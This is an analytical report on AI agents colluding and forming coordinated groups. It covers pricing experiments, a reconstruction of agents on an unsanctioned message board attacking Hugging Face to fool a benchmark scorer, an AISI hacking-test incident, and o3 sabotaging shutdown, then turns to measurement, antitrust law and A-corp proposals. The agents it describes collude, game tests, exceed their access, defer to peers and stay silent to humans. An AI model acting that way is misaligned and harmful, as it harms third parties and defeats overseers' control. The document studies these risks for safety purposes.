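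*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives price levels for a similar game. The agents mostly ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told "patient" agents to consider profits over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to consider only immediate profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
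| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two agents running on the same model colluded or competed depending on the goals the researchers gave them. Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the theory of price fixing predicts. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Adding a fourth and fifth seller also lowered prices, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that up to eight agents colluded. The two studies used different models and markets, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

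Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared copies of one AI system with mixtures of different systems in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products. Collusion in this market usually means dividing it, with each firm concentrating on a different product. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms exceeded the specialisation and concentration expected under ordinary competition.

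| Models running the two firms | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast and a copy | 3.20 |
| GPT-5 Mini and a copy | 2.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and a copy | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

These scores come from 90 runs with no rule against collusion, and half of those runs received the top score. The mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the pairs of copies 2.98. Scores typically varied by about one point between runs, so the difference of 0.24 could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion. Writing a ban into the agents' instructions hardly helped, as 44 per cent of runs still showed severe collusion. A system of automatic warnings, fines and suspensions cut that figure to 6 per cent and lowered the average score of every pair, including the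 pairs of copies.

The scores measure the outcome, not how the firms reached it. In the study that this one builds on, each firm could make one of the products more cheaply. Two firms could each concentrate on the product they made more cheaply, without regard to the other, and the market would look divided. To establish coordination, a researcher would have to show that one firm changed its output because of what the other did.

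In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four firms run by inexpensive models from four companies. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured how much of the extra profit available from perfect collusion the firms obtained. Four copies of Claude obtained 79 per cent of it, four of Gemini 72 per cent, four of DeepSeek 24 per cent and four of GPT none. The GPT copies lost profit by pricing too high rather than by competing. Their prices drifted above even the level that would have been best for them jointly, so customers still overpaid. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence that sellers are coordinating.

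As a group, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the unmixed ones. Compared with unmixed markets of the same models, mixed markets were more collusive when they included Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, and less collusive when they included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one firm using each company's model was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed market. When two of the four firms used GPT, prices never settled, whatever the other two used.

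Mixing models thus reduced collusion on the wiki but had no consistent effect in the markets. One likely reason is that a copy on the wiki had to guess where others had written before it could learn anything from them, so different habits kept the models from finding each other's writing. In Lee's markets, every firm saw every price in each round, and a firm with different habits had 200 rounds to adjust.

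If this explanation is right, a shared model is good evidence of a bloc when agents cannot observe one another, and weaker evidence when they can. In Drexler's proposal, inspectors from different companies would then be less likely to make the same mistake or come up with the same secret signal, but they might still learn to cooperate if they could watch one another's decisions for long enough. The limits on communication and memory therefore matter as much as the variety of models.

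## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

The largest group in those experiments had 128 members, and the researchers had given it a place to meet. In July 2026, a group almost ten times as large formed without anyone planning it, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another, organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

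Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings can be used to check whether the number of agents, or the model they ran on, could have predicted how many would act together.

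### From tens of thousands to 700

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave each its own isolated environment and a puzzle from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. To solve a puzzle, an agent must use a specified flaw in a given program to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents joined an unsanctioned message board, where they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, although some only briefly.

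OpenAI has not published the exact number launched. If it was 20,000, the size of the attacking group breaks down as follows:

20,000 × 0.06 × 0.58 ≈ 700.

Here 0.06 is the share of agents that joined the board, and 0.58 is the share of board members that joined the attack. The 0.58 understates members' willingness to attack, because some had finished their runs before the attack began.

A headcount gives only the figure of 20,000. By Critch and Krueger's rule, the agents were separate systems working for one company both before and after they found the board, so the case remained single/multi when the group formed.

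The shared model was not a good predictor of group membership either. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one internal research model, but many copies of that model did not join the group. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had harder puzzles and more room to reason. The other 5 per cent of attackers ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

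Most of the agents that stayed out probably never came across the board, so they had not necessarily refused to join. Almost all of those that spent time there joined the attack. Knowing an agent's model may therefore help predict what it does once it meets a group, even if it does not help predict whether it will meet one.

However, the agents on the board were not typical. As Anderson pointed out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been more willing than others to join an attack, so the 90 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how many of the agents launched would have attacked if they had all found the board.

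The number of agents launched still mattered. At the same rate of joining, an average of 0.6 agents would have joined the board in a test with ten agents, too few for a group. More agents also meant more chances of a rare discovery, which one agent could then share with the others. On 10 July a single agent found working Hugging Face login details and shared them with the rest.

### What held the group together

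The members faced a common obstacle. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its puzzles are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI counted 198 puzzles, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. Per puzzle, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others.

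Within hours of meeting, the agents worked out how to produce the right answer to any puzzle without solving it. They believed this would not be enough, because the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answer. A way around that check would help every agent, whichever puzzle it had. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer.

OpenAI's scorer did not perform the check the agents expected, so the answers they already had would have passed. Some agents had read about the check in the benchmark's published description and told others, so the mistake spread through the board along with useful discoveries.

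The board also let agents respond to one another quickly. The first message was a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. On 11 July, the share of board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that the attack could work. A common signal could explain the timing, as it could for voters who all read the same poll, but it would not explain why the agents then took on different parts of the work.

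A few agents handed out many of the assignments. One of them, PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. But most attackers also had their own reasons for joining. The investigators had AI agents label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

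| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The coordinators therefore probably did more to organise the work than to recruit the workers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

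Shared rules helped the agents stay out of one another's way. A resource could have an "owner", and agents posted words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner then fell silent. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and put a copy in the file's place, and the owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

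Some agents also put their own puzzles at risk. Coordinators looked for volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's run but would teach the others something. Olson's argument about large groups would suggest that most agents would leave this to others, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding.

One explanation is that many volunteers had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 agents, and the volunteer values another agent's success a tenth as much as its own. Volunteering is then worth 300 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.3 of its own success, so an agent would volunteer if its chance of passing were 5 per cent but not if it were 50 per cent.

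Two cases fit this explanation. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another proposed a type of experiment but pulled out of its own trial because the risk to its puzzle seemed too high.

### Disorder, silence and the end of the attack

The agents cooperated unevenly. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

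The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period Wijk and colleagues studied. They think the group did some things no agent could have done alone, but they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Knowing the group's aim would not have been enough to predict how well it would do, as was also true of the agents that built a game for Anthropic.

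Hammond and colleagues' categories fit different parts of the incident. The attack was collusion, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted the agents to cooperate. It was miscoordination when agents with a common aim duplicated work. These labels help explain why better cooperation among the agents would have made matters worse for everyone else, but they do not help predict the group's size.

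A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But none alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the probability of all of them staying silent would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 170,000.

So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1 per cent, or their decisions were not independent, or both. Some agents saw no way to contact a human, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. The large number of participants gave the public almost no protection, as can happen with a coup that needs many helpers.

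At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The drop is only weak evidence that the coordinators kept the group together, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue since the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know. On 13 July, another agent took on an important coordinating role.

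The group's work also remained usable after its members had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. A count of the agents running that day would not have included the stopped agents whose work they used.

### An unusual test

OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later evaluation, it found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Agents working for ordinary customers would therefore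 be much less likely to form a group like this one.

The main model's training history was also unusual. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and an earlier unsanctioned message board existed during part of that training. Another company's model might not have looked for other agents.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they covered and could remove confidential information from their report. Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 records they read came from agents that had used the board, so they had good coverage of the group but no comparable sample of agents that never found the board.

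The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, some of which ran to millions of tokens. The figure of 700 attackers depends on its classifications. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, since copies of it had taken part in the attack.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but other details of the wording could have affected how readily the agents looked for help.

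### Training agents to work for one another

Anderson sees the incident as evidence that a group can be unsafe even when checks on its individual members find little wrong. A 2025 case shows this more clearly. Hackers used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to separate Claude agents, so a check on any one task could miss the campaign. In the Hugging Face case, one agent reasoned that it should continue partly because its peers were already attacking.

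Anderson also warns that agents that behave well in most situations may all fail in the same one. The bank with ten agents faced this problem when a rare faulty update reached all of them. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to share the fault.

Anderson also expects groups of misbehaving agents to become more ambitious than their members, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to seek help. This lesson has weaker support, since the OpenAI agents, as Anderson acknowledges, kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

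The agents' readiness to cooperate may have come from training. OpenAI trains models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks under another agent's direction. According to Anderson, the company believes this training played an important part in making the agents defer to one another. OpenAI also thinks their improvised communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, deferring to an agent that had no authority to approve the action.

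If subagent training is the cause, a developer can raise or lower its agents' capacity to coordinate without changing how many it runs, so the same number of agents given the same impossible puzzles could form groups of very different sizes. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on subagent tasks. But training agents to ignore one another would have drawbacks. Anderson points out that users also want agents to cooperate on large jobs and to avoid fighting when their tasks clash.

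Some critics say that OpenAI and many commentators kept treating the incident as a problem with a single agent. The criticism fits the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a further incident in early July did not see the significance of the contact between agents.

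The objection is less fair to the later investigations. OpenAI lists unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals among four patterns that contributed to the attack, and Wijk and colleagues studied the collaboration in detail. The other two patterns, cheating and persistence on impossible tasks, can occur in an agent working alone. Because these patterns also helped drive agents to the board, an analysis of the group still needs to explain the behaviour of its individual members.

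Other commentators, by contrast, described the agents as secret "civilizations". Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, attributes the strong reaction partly to years of stories about superintelligent AI escaping human control. "Civilization" suggests far more unity and permanence than the evidence supports, but the attackers could count as a coordination bloc with much less of both.

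### A smaller case with Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and it also left accounts and other material that later agents found and used.

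AISI had allowed internet access, switched off safety filters and misconfigured some of the tasks, so similar caution applies to this case. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort that included trying to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs, so even if its agents had joined a group at the 6 per cent rate assumed for OpenAI's, only two or three would have done so.

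## Identifying and measuring coordination before harm occurs

In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff could look up how many agents they had launched, but they had no similar way to learn that about 700 of them would soon attack one company together. Classifying risks by coordinated group has practical value only if someone can identify the groups before they act. If no one can, critics could call the classification circular.

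### Weighting actors by size

A plain headcount gives a company with one computer the same weight as a company with a million. The effective number of actors corrects for this. It is

1/Σ*s*²,

where *s* is each actor's share of some resource, and Σ means adding up the squares for all the actors. The result is the number of equal-sized actors that would give the same sum. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed it in 1979 as a way to count the parties in a parliament.

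Suppose three companies own 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a country's AI computing power. The squares of their shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If the two smaller companies act as one, the computing power is split equally and the number falls to 2.0. If the two larger companies act as one instead, it falls to about 1.5.

The formula shows how much difference a bloc makes, but an analyst has to know who belongs to the bloc before using it. The result also depends on which resource the analyst measures. If the same three companies employed equal numbers of engineers, their effective number would be 3 by that measure.

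Very different situations can also give the same result. If one company had 70 per cent of the computing power and thirty others had 1 per cent each, the effective number would again be about 2.0, as it is for two equal companies, even though the largest company would have more than twice as much computing power as all the others combined.

### Adjusting for correlation

Another measure comes from survey research, where interviewing ten members of one family teaches a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers. It uses the correlation between actors, *ρ*, which is 0 if one actor's behaviour gives no clue to another's and 1 if the two always behave alike. If every pair of actors has the same correlation, the effective number of *N* actors is

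*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

The formula defines the effective number as the number of independent actors whose average would vary as much as the average of the *N* correlated actors. If one actor's behaviour has variance *σ*², the average of *N* independent actors has variance *σ*²/*N*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*, because the actors' ups and downs cancel out less.

For 1,200 agents, about as many as joined the message board in the Hugging Face incident, and an invented correlation of 0.05, the formula gives an effective number of 1,200/60.95, or about 20. A hundred agents with the same correlation have an effective number of about 17, and adding more can never raise it above 1/*ρ*, which is 20. A company that hoped for 1,200 independent checks from its 1,200 agents would get the equivalent of about 20, even though any two of the agents seemed almost unrelated.

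When some pairs of agents are more correlated than others, an analyst can put the average correlation into the formula, but this hides how the group is made up. In two hypothetical groups of 1,200 agents, members of the same bloc always behave alike, and the agents are otherwise independent. On any day, each agent has a 1% chance of being inclined to join a sabotage that needs 200 agents.

| Make-up of the group | Effective number | Chance of sabotage on a given day |
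|---|---|---|
| 20 blocs of 60 agents | about 20 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| One bloc of 267 and 933 separate agents | about 20 | about 1 in 100 |

With blocs of 60, four blocs have to be inclined on the same day. The bloc of 267 can act alone.

The most serious limitation is that the formula relies on correlation, which can occur without coordination. The voters who all stayed at home after reading the same poll would be highly correlated even though they hadn't coordinated. Coordination can also occur without positive correlation. Suppose the two mountain rescue drones toss a coin each morning to decide which will search the northern valley and which the southern. They cooperate perfectly, yet their choices have a correlation of −1, where the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. At a correlation of −0.9, it would count the two drones as 20 independent actors. Any team that divides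 up its work can look like this, so a low correlation doesn't prove that agents are working separately.

### When several companies count as one

The case about the football teams is one of a series of American decisions on whether related businesses are one actor or several. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids separate businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A business that acts alone breaks the Act only if it threatens to monopolise a market.

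The U.S. Supreme Court gave its main answer in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld owned all of Regal, which made steel tubing. When a former Regal officer started a rival firm, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the supplier of the rival's tubing mill. The supplier backed out, and the rival opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded damages that came to about $7.5 million after mandatory tripling.

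The jurors had considered signs of separateness, such as whether the two companies had their own managers, offices, clients and bank accounts. The Supreme Court rejected this approach by five votes to three and reversed the verdict. It held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot conspire with each other, because they have "a complete unity of interest". It compared them to a team of horses with one driver. How much freedom the parent gave its subsidiary made no difference, since the parent could take full control at any moment.

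Under this test, two units can count as one even if they exchange little information, which is the opposite of Critch and Krueger's rule for machines. The U.S. Supreme Court also showed how companies can evade a rule that counts legal entities. In 1951 it had held that two subsidiaries of the drinks company Seagram were guilty of conspiring. Seagram then turned its subsidiaries into divisions, which the law treated as parts of a single company.

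In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League*, the teams used the same reasoning to defend an exclusive ten-year licence they had given Reebok to make caps with their logos. American Needle, which lost its own licence, had sued. The teams argued that they were one enterprise because no team can play football alone. The justices unanimously disagreed, pointing out that although a nut and a bolt work only together, an agreement between a nut maker and a bolt maker is still an agreement.

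The teams in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* shared an interest in promoting the league, but each owned its logo and could have sold licences by itself if they had not agreed otherwise. Almost forty years of joint licensing did not prove that they were a single business, because firms may have stopped competing as a result of their agreement. The test therefore depends on what the parties would do without the agreement, which an observer cannot tell just from seeing them act together.

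The justices left the lower courts to decide, as a separate question, whether the cooperation was harmful. They expected many of the teams' joint decisions to be lawful, because teams have to cooperate to schedule games. People classifying AI risk could likewise first judge whether actors form a bloc, and then ask Hammond and colleagues' question about whether people want the cooperation.

The legal test has a gap that matters more for AI than for competition law. In Copperweld, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that one firm with the market power of two can restrain trade as much as two firms acting together. Congress accepted this gap because judging every decision of a single firm might discourage it from competing hard. People who classify AI risks don't have this reason to overlook dangers from a single united actor.

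Judges also have an advantage because they can look up who owns a company. The Copperweld ruling covers only wholly owned subsidiaries, and the justices did not decide how to treat partly owned ones. With AI agents, even complete ownership may be a poor guide to actual control. The horses in the comparison obey their driver, but hundreds of the agents OpenAI launched joined an attack it did not want, even though it was entitled to control all of them.

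### Great powers and alliances

Scholars of international relations faced a similar choice and kept both measures. Polarity is the number of great powers, and polarisation is how far states cluster into opposing alliances. David Rapkin, William Thompson and Jon Christopherson distinguished the two in *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era* (1979). In the same year, Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* that the number of poles depends on the strength of individual states, not on their alliances. He judged strength by population and territory, resources, economy, armed forces, and political stability and competence.

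Early in 1914, Europe had six great powers in two camps. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy faced France, Russia and Britain. If the six had been equally strong, their effective number would have been 6 when counted as states and 2 when counted as camps.

Scholars often measure polarisation from formal treaties, but treaties did not predict the camps of the First World War very well. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary, yet it stayed neutral in 1914 and joined their enemies in 1915. Britain had no treaty obligation to fight for France or Russia, but it fought beside them from August 1914. Moving Italy to the other side would lower the invented figure of 2 to 1.8, since one camp would have two members and the other four.

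Waltz thought the number of powers still mattered after they had formed alliances. Germany needed to keep Austria-Hungary as an ally, so Austria-Hungary could draw it into a war despite being weaker. The superpowers of the Cold War depended less on their allies. When China broke with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, the blocs became looser, but the world still had two superpowers. A single count could not show both the change in the blocs and the unchanged number of superpowers.

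This is a good precedent for recording both how many AI systems there are and how they are grouped. But scholars can read most treaties and see most armies, while AI agents may form a group without leaving any public record.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem through liability law. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

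Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a human principal, much as banking rules connect a payment to a known customer. Thick identity connects the action to a lasting unit, made up of one or more AI systems, that has stable and coherent goals.

Thin identity would lead the investigators to the user, but the user did not know what the agents were doing and could hardly have stopped them. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system that could punish a shop for murders committed by an employee but could never punish the employee. The shop's managers cannot watch everyone all the time, while the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them. They argue that the law will likewise need to act on AI agents directly when their owners cannot supervise every decision. For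 example, a court could confiscate money that an agent needs for its goals.

A penalty of this kind deters an agent only if it falls on the right unit. To show what the right unit is, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame.

If Betty doesn't care about her twin Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty, so the law has to tell them apart and punish Betty. But if the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty all her property before a court can take it. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both. There are two people in both cases, so a court cannot decide what to do by counting them.

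The twins also show why a shared goal can matter even without a joint plan. If Betty knows that Anna will keep pursuing what they both want, the threat of punishment deters Betty less.

Arbel and colleagues describe six obstacles to finding such units among AI systems:

- Agents work in swarms, which may have one set of goals or many.
- Agents built on different companies' models can work together closely.
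- An agent can change piece by piece, as it receives new weights, instructions and memories, until little of the original remains.
- Some agents exist for only a few minutes, while others may last for years.
- A copy may share all of the original's memories and instructions or only some of them.
- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights. Its behaviour can mislead too, because agents with different goals may act alike and agents with the same goal may act differently.

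What an AI system treats as "itself" may also depend on what people tell it. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, although the models may just have been responding to a more dramatic prompt.

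### Giving AI systems a reason to sort themselves

Arbel and colleagues propose creating conditions in which AI systems would sort themselves by goals, instead of a better way to measure those goals. They would do this through a new kind of company, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, owned by identifiable people but run by AI systems. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

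An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that gave it full control of the A-corp. It could give other agents tokens with narrower powers, such as inspecting a network's settings or spending up to $100. The law would recognise only actions that carried a valid key or token. A public registry would list the owners, which would establish thin identity. Investigators could trace each action back through the tokens to the manager's key.

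Thick identity would come from the manager's own interests. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. If the manager shared its key with a system that had different goals, that system could spend everything, and no court would recognise the manager's complaint. The manager would therefore share full control only with systems it confidently expected to have the same goals.

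Suppose an A-corp has £1,000, and its manager thinks there is a probability *q* that another agent shares its goals. If the manager hands over the key, the A-corp gains £500 if the agent does share them and loses the whole £1,000 if not. Handing over the key is worthwhile if 500*q* is more than 1,000(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above two thirds. Issuing a limited token might gain £200 or lose £100, and would be worthwhile if *q* were above one third. The amount of control an agent received would therefore show how far the manager trusted it.

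This also applies to copies of one model. In Arbel and colleagues' example, one copy has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might at first let the other copy only look up the price of a car to the airport. The Copenhagen copy might accept because it can do nothing without an A-corp's resources.

Arbel and colleagues expect competition to deal with many of the mistakes managers would make. If two systems with conflicting goals both had full control of an A-corp, each would rush to spend the A-corp's funds before the other did. The A-corp would soon run out of money and be unable to pay for the computing power its managers run on. Over time, most surviving A-corps would be those whose controllers wanted the same things. A regulator could then treat each A-corp as one agent without knowing how many AI systems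 it contained.

Arbel and colleagues think too few people would adopt A-corps by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, could not have checked its credentials beforehand. Some agents would forge credentials, and some of their customers would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with. They therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant public actions, and require businesses to verify the registration. A milder version would start with high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

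### Objections to A-corps

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues answer that, whatever AI systems feel, their plan requires only that the systems change course when one way of reaching a goal becomes a worse option, as they already do when a tool is slow or unavailable.

Another worry is that an AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would try to gather resources anyway, in ways that were harder to see. They add that a legal way to prosper would give it more to lose by rebelling. They also expect other A-corps to help stop a rebellion, because those A-corps would profit from trade and public order. This last reply assumes that the other A-corps would not join the rebellion, but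 Yudkowsky expects that very capable systems would.

A-corps might also come to own so much of the economy that people lose control of it. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps, share out the proceeds and keep AI systems out of critical industries. This would work only as long as voters and politicians could stand up to very rich A-corps.

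The managers' incentives also depend on the owners. If a human owner took all the profits, protecting the A-corp's money would not help the AI managers pursue their own goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might let successful managers spend some of the money as they liked, as a kind of salary.

Fines also deter an A-corp less if it has few assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had put into it. Suppose a fraud would bring an A-corp £20,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a fine of £200,000. An A-corp with £50,000 would expect to lose £25,000, so it would be better off staying honest. An A-corp with £30,000 would expect to lose only £15,000, so it would expect to profit from the fraud. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to avoid A-corps that could not cover serious damage,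 but the victims of a fraud may not have chosen to deal with the A-corp.

A group of AI systems might also spread itself across many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But even two A-corps could bring back the problem of the twins. If the same systems, or systems with the same goals, controlled both, a fine on one would leave the other free to carry on. Courts would then need something like the Copperweld test to decide which A-corps to treat as one.

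Competition also eliminates badly organised A-corps only after they fail, so it offers little protection against a disaster that a new A-corp could cause on its first attempt.

### Blocs that shift or stay hidden

Agents form a bloc only on a given matter, so even an accurate list of blocs might not carry over from one task to another. Just ten agents can be divided into blocs in 115,975 ways, and the right division could be different for every task.

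Blocs also change, sometimes within hours. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the message board's members joined the attack in a single day, so a forecast based on the previous day's behaviour would have been far too low. An A-corp would be easier to follow because its legal identity would stay the same as its members changed. But the registry would show only who was inside each A-corp's structure of keys and tokens, not informal alliances between agents in different A-corps.

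A group may also be able to act together without ever having done so. The copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared quiz answers when a rule forbade it, but they often did once the rule was gone. They were not a bloc on sharing answers while the rule applied, because nobody could expect them to break it. They could become one if their instructions changed. An analyst therefore needs to record what a group is able to do together as well as what it is inclined to do. The Copperweld ruling similarly counted a parent company's power to take control, even if the parent never used it.

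Rare cooperation is hard to rule out by observation. Suppose groups of a certain kind would act together against their owner in 1 per cent of runs. The probability of seeing no case in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A company that saw none and then deployed 10,000 such groups could still have about 100 that acted this way.

### What a test before deployment would have to vary

Watching agents do their normal work would reveal little about how they might group themselves in other circumstances. To find out, a developer would have to change the circumstances deliberately and see whether the groupings changed.

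| What the developer varies | What the developer could learn |
|---|---|
| One agent's behaviour | Whether the others respond to it or merely act alike |
| Whether agents can exchange messages or watch one another | Whether closing a channel would stop them from cooperating |
| The number of agents | Whether large groups do things that pairs do not |
| The mixture of models | Whether agents cooperate more easily with their own kind |
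| The agents' goals, and how hard these are to achieve | What would give agents a reason to combine |
| Rules, monitoring and penalties | Whether agents are unable to cooperate or only unwilling |
| The length of the test, and what agents can leave for later ones | Whether groups form slowly or outlast their members |

The company with an AI invoice writer and an AI checker could start with the writer's behaviour and the messages. Suppose it puts 1,000 false invoices through each of three tests, with these invented results:

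| Source of the false invoices | Can the writer send the checker messages? | False invoices approved |
|---|---|---|
| A simple script | No | 50 |
| The AI writer | No | 120 |
| The AI writer | Yes | 400 |

The script's invoices show how often the checker makes ordinary mistakes. The rise to 120 might mean only that the two agents share blind spots, although the writer could also be hiding signals in the invoices. The rise to 400 must involve the messages, but the writer could be deceiving the checker instead of colluding with it. To find out which, the company could give the checker clear proof that an invoice is false. A checker that was only deceived would then reject the invoice, while a colluding checker might still approve it.

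Testing every combination of conditions would be expensive. Five group sizes, three mixtures of models, four tasks, two sets of rules, and a channel that is either open or closed make 240 combinations, or 72,000 runs at 300 runs per combination. The developer could save money by starting with the conditions closest to the planned use. But the groups in OpenAI's tests formed through a channel that nobody had planned, so some runs would have to include communication channels the developer did not intend to provide.

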